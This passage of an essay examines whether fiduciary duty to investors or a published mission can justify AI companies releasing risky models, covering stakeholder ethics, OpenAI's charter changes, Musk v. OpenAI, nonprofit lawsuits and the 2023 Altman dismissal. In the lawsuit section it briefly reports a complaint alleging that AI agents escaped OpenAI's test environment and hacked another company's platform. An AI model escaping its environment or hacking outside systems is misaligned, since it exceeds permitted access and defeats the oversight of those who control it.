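These cases protect outsiders only indirectly. The Massey plaintiffs were shareholders trying to stop the company's sale to another coal producer, and Strine let the sale go ahead. When Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, their insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing itself. Such suits work best in industries that already have detailed safety laws, such as food and aviation.

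Fewer laws bind AI developers, although that is changing. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Directors who knowingly broke such a law to release a model early couldn't use loyalty to shareholders as a defense. Where no law applies, Strine's ruling doesn't forbid an early release, but his advice to boards does. He thinks that treating stakeholders ethically comes before profit, and that the only risk a company should take is that a product already proven safe won't sell.

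### The stakeholder paradox

Directors who may lawfully wait could still feel that they were betraying their investors. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster called this discomfort the stakeholder paradox. *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991) describes a "strategic" manager, who pays attention to workers and neighbours only because they can affect shareholders' returns, and a "multi-fiduciary" manager, who owes every group the loyalty owed to investors. Goodpaster called the first approach business without ethics and the second ethics without business. Managers seemed to need ethical values that went beyond strategy, yet acting on those values seemed illegitimate because investors had trusted them with money for a particular purpose.

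Boatright thought Goodpaster had misunderstood where the duty to shareholders comes from. Like many scholars of corporate law, he doubted that it could rest on ownership. He also rejected contract and agency as its basis, since shareholders don't hire managers or give them instructions. He concluded that the duty rests on public policy, and that society makes managers serve shareholders because the arrangement is useful.

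He drew this from a 1930s debate between the law professors Merrick Dodd and Adolf Berle. Dodd thought companies had a social function as well as a commercial one. Berle feared that managers who no longer had to serve shareholders would answer to nobody until someone devised another duty that courts could enforce. Berle's worry is a good reason for a strict rule, but it is based on the public's interest. If society created the duty for its own benefit, managers can hardly cite it as a reason for endangering society. A defender could reply that useful rules work only if people don't keep reconsidering whether they are useful. That is true of most decisions about dividends, but, as with Jensen's single score, the rule could include a fixed limit on the risk of mass death.

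Marcoux (2003), in *A Fiduciary Argument Against Stakeholder Theory*, gave the duty a firmer moral basis by arguing that some relationships morally require fiduciary duties, as the one between doctor and patient seems to. If the relationship between shareholders and managers has the same features, managers owe shareholders a special loyalty, and a theory that treats all stakeholders alike is morally lacking. The important feature is the vulnerability of investors, who hand over money, can't see most of what managers do with it, and can't write a contract that covers every decision.

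The philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein, in *Shareholder Primacy and Deontology*, replied that if companies owe shareholders fiduciary loyalty because shareholders' contracts are incomplete, it would be unethical for companies to sign incomplete contracts with anyone else. An employee who moves her family across the country for a job can't foresee everything either. If an incomplete contract leaves people so vulnerable that only fiduciary loyalty will protect them, the company would wrong her by hiring her without that loyalty.

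Vulnerability is an even more awkward foundation in the release example, because the Peruvian farmer has no contract and knows less about the company than any shareholder does. Marcoux could fairly answer that the farmer hasn't entrusted anything to the managers. This explains why they should invest the money for the shareholders and not for him, but it doesn't permit them to put his life at risk, any more than parents' duty to feed their own children permits them to endanger the children next door.

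### What investors cannot hand over

Goodpaster's solution to his paradox doesn't depend on why managers owe investors loyalty. He accepted this duty, but argued that nobody can ethically hire someone to do on their behalf what they could not ethically do themselves. He called this the Nemo Dat Principle, after a Latin maxim in property law meaning that nobody gives what they don't have. A thief can't make someone the owner of a stolen painting, because he never owned it. In the same way, investors can't give managers a moral permission that investors don't have themselves.

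Applied to the release example, the argument runs:

1. Investors may not put strangers at serious risk of death merely to make more money.
2. People who act for others don't gain, from that fact alone, permission to do what those others may not do.
3. Releasing the model early would put strangers at serious risk of death merely to make more money for investors.
4. So the managers may not release it on the ground that they are acting for investors.

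The conclusion follows if the premises are true. One test of the first premise is a company whose sole owner runs it herself and faces the same decision. She can't cite a fiduciary duty to investors, because the money is hers. If the release is wrong for her, it is hard to see how selling shares to ten million people and drawing a salary could make it right.

Somebody might deny that it is wrong for her, since most people accept the deadly risks of cars and the model adds only about a 1 in 8 million risk for the farmer. But this is a disagreement about how much risk anyone may impose on strangers, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the person imposing it has shareholders. *Fiduciary Duty and Social Responsibility*, a 2017 article, describes directors as bound to promote the owners' interests as if those interests were their own, but people promoting their own interests still have to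 consider whom they might kill.

The third premise is false if the company has a better reason for releasing the model, such as saving cancer patients or keeping a more dangerous rival out of the market. The argument then doesn't forbid the release. But the directors have to show that the release would save the patients or keep the rival out, and the sole owner could offer the same defence.

### Do jobs create permissions?

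The second premise is the most controversial, because many people accept what philosophers call role morality, the idea that a job can change what someone is allowed to do. Some cases are easy to explain. A man may not cut open his friend's abdomen, but he may hire a surgeon to do it. The surgeon's permission comes from her training and the friend's consent, not from loyalty to the man paying her. An AI company's engineers also have skills that its investors lack, but the 1-in-1,000 chance remains even after they use those skills.

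Goodpaster and Matthews's *Can a Corporation have a Conscience?* discusses Weston, the head of Southern Steel. In private life he worked for better housing and education for black residents and for desegregating the police and local government. At work he removed barriers to equal employment in his plants, but refused to use the company's economic power to press banks, suppliers and officials for civil rights. The paper rejects the idea that people may be moral at home and amoral at work. However, Weston has a better defence than the AI company would, because his critics wanted Southern Steel to fight a wrong in the wider community, whereas the AI company would be asked to stop endangering people itself.

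Defence lawyers are a harder case for Goodpaster's principle. A lawyer may use cross-examination to make a jury doubt a truthful witness and free a client who is probably guilty. If the guilty man tried to discredit her himself, most people would think he was committing a further wrong. So the lawyer seems to have a permission that the client lacks.

The lawyer's permission comes from the trial as a whole. A prosecutor argues the other side, a judge enforces the rules, and anybody might need a lawyer who won't abandon them because they look guilty. But when a chief executive argues in a boardroom for releasing the model, no opponent speaks for the farmer and no neutral judge hears both sides.

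The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers, including defence lawyers, to help clients commit crimes, and allow them to reveal a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain death". A 1-in-1,000 chance of death wouldn't meet that test, so the rule doesn't settle the release example, but it shows that even a very partisan profession has to consider the lives of outsiders.

The philosopher Arthur Applbaum was more sceptical about roles in his 1999 book *Ethics for Adversaries*. He discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who beheaded Louis XVI and later many of the revolutionaries. Sanson could say that he carried out sentences and didn't kill people on his own account. Applbaum argues that a professional name for an act doesn't replace its ordinary description, so an executioner still kills and a lawyer who deceives still deceives. Either act may be justified,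 but only by reasons that the people subjected to it could reasonably accept.

Goodpaster suggested in a note to his 1991 paper that his principle could be extended to law, medicine and other professions, where ethical standards normally reflect what the community expects. That seems the right way to handle licensed risks. If a government agency had examined the model, heard from the people at risk and approved the release, the managers would have a much stronger case, but so would the sole owner, because the permission would come from the agency.

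### Investors who never chose the risk

A large company's investors may seem too remote for any of this to apply to them. A saver's pension fund might hold 100 of the company's 18 billion shares for her, though she didn't pick the company and has never heard of the model. The early release would earn her about $55, and her proportional part of the expected harm is about 1/180,000 of a death, or $79 at the official value.

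A single saver's part in the wrong is tiny, but so is her claim to the profit. If her stake is too small to make her responsible, it is also too small to justify managers endangering a million people on her behalf. If the managers add up all the savers' claims to reach $10 billion, they have to add up the harm as well.

An investor's ignorance of the danger excuses her but not the managers. Suppose a man asks an estate agent to get the best price for his house, and the agent hides a gas leak from the buyers. The seller isn't to blame if he didn't know about the leak, but the agent can't defend himself by saying he acted out of loyalty to the seller, who never asked him to risk anyone's life and had no right to ask.

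Elhauge thinks managers should have more freedom because distant shareholders are insulated from the social and moral pressures that make most people behave decently, while managers have to face neighbours, colleagues and reporters. He adds that a manager who gives up profit for the public is mostly using money that would otherwise have gone on something more self-interested. This is plausible for a donation to a museum, but no executive would otherwise have spent $10 billion on perks, so in the release example the shareholders really would pay. His point about moral pressure still holds, because if managers leave moral judgment to shareholders who have left everything to the managers, nobody considers the people at risk.

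Innocent investors may also keep what they gain. Strine rejects as "nonsense" the textbook idea that shareholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone else with a legitimate claim, citing tobacco, asbestos and opioids. In the release example, the company could pay out the $10 billion as dividends, and if the accident happened a year later, the shareholders would normally keep that money while the families divided whatever the company had left. By contrast, someone who honestly buys a stolen painting generally has to give it back. For AI, Strine would pass liability up through the chain of companies until it reached one with enough money to pay, and on to individual investors if none could. That would give investors a reason to ask about safety, but it would also ruin some savers who never knew what they owned.

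### What the duty is for

A board that decides to wait still has duties to its investors. If two testing programmes would reduce the risk equally and one costs $2 billion less, the directors should choose the cheaper one. They should tell the market about the delay promptly and not sell their own shares first. They can't exaggerate the danger to protect a competing product in which they have a stake. Money the company earns safely belongs to the investors, not to the directors' favourite causes.

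Goodpaster (2017), in *Human Dignity and the Common Good*, calls the duty to shareholders "provisional" because obligations to other people limit it. He attaches a similar condition to stakeholder theory, since a company can satisfy its stakeholders and still act wrongly. In *Times of Insight* (2022), he wrote that he had come to appreciate Friedman's warnings about executives who use corporate power for public ends, because he had seen companies take sides in party politics. The two positions are consistent. Executives need some authority from the owners to spend the company's money on a political cause, but they don't need it to refuse to endanger strangers, because the owners never had the right to endanger them.

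Fiduciary duty can't determine how much risk is too much or how to weigh cancer patients against accident victims. It becomes relevant again once a risk is small enough that anyone may impose it. If the added chance of the accident were 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1, and most people would probably let the sole owner release her model. Directors in the same position would have a strong reason to release theirs, because waiting would cost their investors $10 billion. If they waited anyway, they would owe those investors a good explanation.

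## Whether a published mission is a promise to humanity

An executive who can't justify a dangerous release by appealing to investors' interests may appeal to the company's mission instead. The leading AI companies say they serve humanity, but humanity has given them very little compared with investors, who gave money, and most people have never heard of these missions. So it isn't obvious that the companies have promised humanity anything, or that a promise would help the people in danger.

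### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's founders announced the organization on 11 December 2015, in a statement that Conn (2015) reposted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. They wanted to develop "digital intelligence" in whatever way was most likely to benefit everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They admitted that the outcome was uncertain. Under the certificate of incorporation they filed in Delaware, the nonprofit would fund AI research that benefited the public, would seek to make its technology open source "when applicable", and would not exist for anyone's private gain.

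OpenAI's 2018 Charter replaced digital intelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The mission became to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter's language is much firmer than the 2015 announcement's. OpenAI accepted a primary fiduciary duty to humanity and committed to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity". It also said that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it.

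American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax filing, and the programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's from 2016 to 2024. The 2018 filing no longer included a wish to share OpenAI's plans openly. In 2022 OpenAI added the word "safely", making its goal AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the 2024 filing, released in November 2025, omitted both "safely" and the phrase about returns. The Charter's sentence about AGI had replaced them.

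Gioino (2026) reported fears that OpenAI would care less about safety now that its mission statement no longer included the word "safely". The deletion is weak evidence of that, because the mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter never contained the word. The removal of the phrase about being free from the need to generate a financial return matters more, since a company with ordinary shareholders could hardly have kept it. In a letter defending its restructuring to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the founders' 2015 announcement didn't mention AGI, and the letter's summary leaves out the announcement's statement that OpenAI would be free from the need to generate a financial return.

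OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. A comparison on index.vn found that OpenAI had moved from making commitments for itself to offering suggestions to the whole technology industry. The pseudonymous writer caput, in *Their principles*, pointed out that "we envision" and "we believe" had replaced "we commit" and "we will". OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter, though, which was still online in June. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, lists the commitment to help a careful rival among the things that survived.

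In its charter, Anthropic gives its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI. Elsewhere it describes its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI, a goal it could in principle pursue without building any. Google DeepMind now says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The clearest commitment from its parent company, Google, was a 2018 list of uses of AI it would not pursue, beginning with technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google deleted that list in February 2025.

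### An aim or a promise

Latsonas imagines a friend called Ben, who has lectured everyone for years about the damage eating meat does to the planet, and who then orders a steak. His friends may think less of him, but they can't tell him to send it back, because he never owed them a vegan diet. If Ben had collected $500 from each of them to open a vegan restaurant, and it served steak, they would have a much better complaint, because he got their money by telling them what he would do with it.

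A promise is normally made to someone, who gains a claim to the thing promised and can release the promiser. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a promiser must communicate an intention to take on an obligation. Others add that the recipient must accept the promise, or at least not refuse it. Humanity is a poor fit for the recipient on any of these accounts, because it can't accept an offer and OpenAI would have nobody to ask for a release if circumstances changed.

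In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon puts less weight on ceremony. He thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because of what people owe to those whose expectations they have deliberately raised. Suppose a woman assures her neighbour that she will feed his cat while he is away, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, and both of them understand this. She then has to feed the cat unless he releases her or she has a special justification. This is true even if he hasn't yet booked his holiday.

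Scanlon has a weaker principle for people who lead others, even carelessly, to expect something. They must take reasonable steps to prevent losses caused by that expectation, and an early warning is often enough. Under this principle, OpenAI could have given up its wish for openness by announcing the change early enough. A warning wouldn't release it from the stronger obligation that an assurance creates. The Charter's commitments look like assurances, since people use words such as "commit" and "fiduciary" when they want others to trust them.

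The opposing view is that a mission statement only announces an aim, and that everybody knows this. Courts often agree, and use the term "puffery" for vague claims that no sensible buyer would rely on. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard sued over the company's published ethics code after its chief executive resigned for breaking it. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017, calling such a code "inherently aspirational". A mission to "benefit humanity" is vaguer than an ethics code, and no company can guarantee that it will succeed.

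That seems right about the missions but wrong about the commitments. OpenAI can't make sure that AGI benefits everyone, but it can choose whether to stop competing with a rival. A reader of the Charter in 2018 could reasonably have taken the mission as a hope and the commitment to stop competing as a promise.

### Who counted on it

Donors have the clearest claim to have relied on OpenAI's words. Elon Musk gave it about $38 million, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and investor Peter Thiel among its other backers. Employees also relied on OpenAI's words. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, told *Wired* in 2016 that rivals had offered him two or three times what he thought he was worth. The tax authorities relied on the stated mission when they exempted OpenAI from tax. Some legislators may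 also have relied on it and worried less about the company as a result, although that is hard to prove.

The farmer in Peru has never heard of OpenAI's mission, so he hasn't relied on it, and OpenAI can't have assured him of it. On Scanlon's stronger principle, then, OpenAI has broken no promise to him. But a promise made to one person can be for the sake of another. If a woman promises her dying brother that she will raise his two-year-old son and then abandons the boy, she wrongs the boy, even though she made the promise to his father. Similarly, OpenAI made its promise to donors and employees for the sake of people like the farmer.

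The comparison also suggests that donors alone shouldn't be able to release OpenAI from its mission. If every donor had agreed in 2019 that the company could do as it liked with their money, the people the gifts were for would still have lost something. Similarly, under charity law, a donor who has made a gift for a public purpose generally can't cancel that purpose later, because the money is no longer the donor's.

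### Whether it could excuse the danger

In the release example, suppose releasing early is worth $2 to each person on Earth. The total gain is $16 billion, and the expected harm is $14.2 billion. Each person's gain is also slightly more than the official value of their added risk, so before the release the company could claim to be keeping a promise to benefit everyone. But that promise would do little to protect the million people who might die.

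The company might go further and cite the promise to justify the release, but ordinary promises don't give people permission to endanger others. A man who has promised to get his daughter to the airport may not drive through a crowd to keep his word. If promises created such permissions, anyone could get one by making a suitable promise to a friend. The AI company's case is a little harder because the people it endangers are also the ones it promised to benefit, and people do accept danger in return for a benefit. But unlike a patient who agrees to an operation, humanity hasn't consented.

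OpenAI's phrase about fiduciary duty supports a better argument. A guardian may agree to a risky heart operation for a two-year-old who can't consent. If a company really is humanity's fiduciary, perhaps it may likewise accept a risk on humanity's behalf.

This argument starts weakly, because publishing a statement doesn't make anyone a child's guardian; a parent or a court has to appoint one. A guardian must also decide for the sake of that particular child. She can't approve an operation that is bad for him because it will help other children, and she can't take a fee from the surgeon. The company in the release example would collect $10 billion, and it would be deciding for eight billion people with conflicting interests, including the cancer patient who wants the model now and the healthy child who could wait. If the company did owe humanity a fiduciary duty, it would be less free to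 gamble than an ordinary business.

So a mission can only add to what a company owes. A developer that had never published one would have the same duty not to endanger the farmer, and OpenAI's Charter restates part of that duty in its commitment on harmful uses. A mission may also give directors a further reason for caution, and OpenAI's board cited the company's mission when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

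### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, sued OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his donations to a charity and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the change in structure but offered an early trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Musk's lawyer looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had known the money was for the public's benefit.

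In a motion that October, OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce, and that he had no right to sue over one. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk relied partly on a California statute about soliciting donations, which he read as letting him sue over the misuse of his gifts if OpenAI had "solicited" them. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes the two sides' arguments over whether it had.

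On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, so it answered neither question. The judge adopted its advisory verdict the same day. Musk had three years to sue from when he learned, or should have learned, of the alleged breach. According to Daily Journal, he dated the breach to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

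Musk had sought up to $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman. He called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). An antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained undecided (SFist, 2026). According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the appeal will probably depend on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed.

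A three-year limit makes sense for a dispute between a donor and a charity, because memories fade and organisations need to plan. It suits a promise to humanity badly, since a child born in 2023 could not have complained by 2022. The case was also a poor test of whether donors can protect the public, because the donor who could afford to sue was a competitor. OpenAI argued that he had "unclean hands" after trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says the jury never reached that defence.

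### Attorneys general and the public

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were better placed than Musk to sue. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, told them that the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit were the public, including the people of both states. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, far longer than Musk had. Instead of suing, the two officials accepted conditions on the restructuring. Charity law gives them no similar power over companies that were never charities, such as Anthropic and Google.

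On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Their claims do not depend on the companies having made a promise. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or comfort of a whole community.

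Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the AI companies' own warnings as evidence that they knew of the danger. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and describes AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform.

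Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, but the plaintiffs want a judge to rule that building AGI is illegal. They are also suing the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to guard that mission.

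A private plaintiff can use the unfair competition law only after losing money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat. That argument could succeed, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Oddly, an advocacy group may then sue because its staff spent time on the danger, while a person who is in danger can't sue until they lose money or property.

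Even if the nonprofits overcome that obstacle, a judge may well hesitate to halt an industry under a general statute when Congress and the state legislature have chosen not to. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Public officials are making narrower requests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight more states sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want the court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida's misrepresentation claim comes closest to treating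 a company's published words as binding, but it concerns what OpenAI said about a product rather than its mission.

The companies being sued for building dangerous AI also face a lawsuit with the opposite complaint. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report that the plaintiffs in this second suit accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

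## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in the name of the company's mission. By the following Tuesday, he was set to return and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Between those dates, one of the four told executives that the company's collapse would be consistent with its mission. If she was right, a duty to humanity can take priority over the company's survival as well as its investors' profits.

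### Friday to Tuesday

The nonprofit's board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, its chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. OpenAI (2023) announced that these four had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and promptly resigned from the company.

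Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not fired Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications", according to Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Murati pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, but on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

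By Monday, Nadella had committed to hiring Altman and said that anyone else leaving OpenAI was welcome at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, who was on the board, also signed. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (Irish Times, 2023) reported that venture capital investors were exploring legal action and that the directors were prepared to test whether the staff would really quit.

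On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The next day Nadella welcomed the board changes as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance", according to Fortune (2023).

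### "Consistent with the mission"

The employees' letter made the remark about the company's collapse famous. In the text reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the staff accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff attributed the remark to the whole board and did not mention what had prompted it.

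During the negotiations, a lawyer for OpenAI argued that the directors were legally required to resign at once, because they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. Toner took this as intimidation. When the lawyer warned that dismissing Altman could lead to the company's collapse, she replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." She explained the remark in a December 2023 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which appears in Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She said she had meant that the mission didn't, by definition, require OpenAI to go on existing, and that the directors had worked hard to keep the company going.

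In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that executives told the board at a meeting that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Asked whether he agreed with her, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would, but at that time his answer was "definitely" no.

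The accounts agree that Toner made the remark and roughly on what she said. They differ on whether she was answering a lawyer or the executives, though both may have been in the room. The staff's version is the harshest because the phrase "allowing the company to be destroyed", which was the staff's own wording, suggests a plan. In Toner's version, she was responding to a warning from the other side. Neither she nor Sutskever described her as proposing to close the company.

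The wording also changed as reporters repeated it. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Robison (2023) covered the *Journal* interview the day it came out and put "align with the mission" in quotation marks.

### Candour and safety

Many people concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman to protect humanity from dangerous AI. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed their "religion of 'effective altruism'". Members of that movement try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. Robison reported that Toner denied that motive after leaving the board. Toner wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had no wish to slow its work.

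The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had described their reasons accurately in November, but had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

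OpenAI didn't publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached these conclusions. The committee that commissioned it was also in an awkward position, because its members had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley later testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, while Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

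The former directors have since given examples. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board", and said the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. In January 2026 the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit unsealed parts of several depositions. Alex Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, described six incidents that McCauley confirmed had contributed to the decision:

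- Altman told the board that a safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model, which the directors came to believe was untrue.
- He didn't tell them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
- He misreported OpenAI's legal department as having said that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need that review.
- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
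- He didn't tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

Some of the evidence behind the former directors' allegations was second-hand. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he hadn't spoken to the other people he named as witnesses. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

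The directors also had quarrels with Altman. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with him. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman then tried to get her off the board. These motives are a reason to want the evidence made public, though they don't make the allegations false.

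Toner told the jury in May 2026 that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was decided on timing and did not settle who was right about Altman.

McCauley's list helps explain the claim that the dismissal wasn't about safety. Three of the six incidents concerned safety reviews and a fourth concerned the board's lack of a safety expert, but none, as McCauley confirmed them, included a finding that a model had endangered anyone. A hospital's trustees might likewise dismiss a chief executive for giving them false infection figures without knowing of any patient who was harmed. Their reason would be dishonesty, but the figures would matter because of the patients. Similarly, the OpenAI directors accused Altman of misleading them, and the duty to humanity explains why they thought they needed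 the truth.

The candidates in the 2023 dispute over a safety expert included Paul Christiano, a researcher who later became one of Anthropic's first trustees. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

### May a nonprofit let its company fail?

A charity exists for a purpose, and its survival matters only as far as it serves that purpose. If a medical charity discovered that its only clinic was infecting more people than it cured, its trustees should close the clinic, even if the clinic brought in all the charity's money. OpenAI's nonprofit set up its capped-profit company in 2019 to pay for the mission, so the same reasoning applies:

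1. The directors' job was to advance the mission.
2. The company was a means of advancing it.
3. If keeping the company alive would set the mission back, the directors should let it fail.

OpenAI's Charter, which investors and employees had agreed to put ahead of their returns, supports the idea that the company's destruction could serve its mission. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival, and a company that kept that promise might not survive. Even Sutskever, who wanted the company to survive, accepted this idea for extreme circumstances. He and Toner may have disagreed about whether the circumstances in November 2023 were anywhere near that extreme.

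Lawyers at Foley & Lardner, an American law firm, were more sceptical. They pointed out that Delaware courts judge nonprofit directors by standards developed for for-profit companies. They doubted that the law lets directors put the "difficult to ascertain interests" of all humanity first, to the exclusion of the company's investors and employees.

Those standards may not help investors much. They cover a director's honesty, care and conflicts of interest, and a director can meet them all while serving a charitable purpose. The Delaware case that Foley & Lardner cite, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), concerned a charitable foundation, and the court also held that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. Toner could argue from this that the goals came first, while OpenAI's lawyer could argue that the company was by far the charity's most valuable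 asset, so directors who let it collapse would need strong evidence that its survival would have been worse.

A stronger objection is that humanity's interests are hard to ascertain. Investors can tell a board what they want, and anyone can check whether the shares went up, but directors who claim to act for humanity could defend almost any decision that way. Jensen had the same fear about managers with many aims. This is a reason to make such directors explain their decisions, and the OpenAI directors explained very little.

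Foley & Lardner also questioned whether the directors had been careful enough, a separate issue from whom they served. The directors appointed two interim chief executives within days and seem to have ignored a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their duty to humanity required planning at least as careful as a duty to investors would have.

The warning that the directors would break the law by not resigning also looks too strong. WilmerHale judged that they had the authority to dismiss Altman, but didn't say whether they could then have let the company collapse. No judge had to answer that question, because Altman's return removed the investors' reason to sue.

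### Would the public have been safer?

The directors had a legal right to let OpenAI fail, but doing so would have done the public little good if the same people had carried on the work elsewhere. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised all OpenAI employees jobs in a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Microsoft also had the computers needed for the work and, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, rights to everything OpenAI developed during their agreement except AGI.

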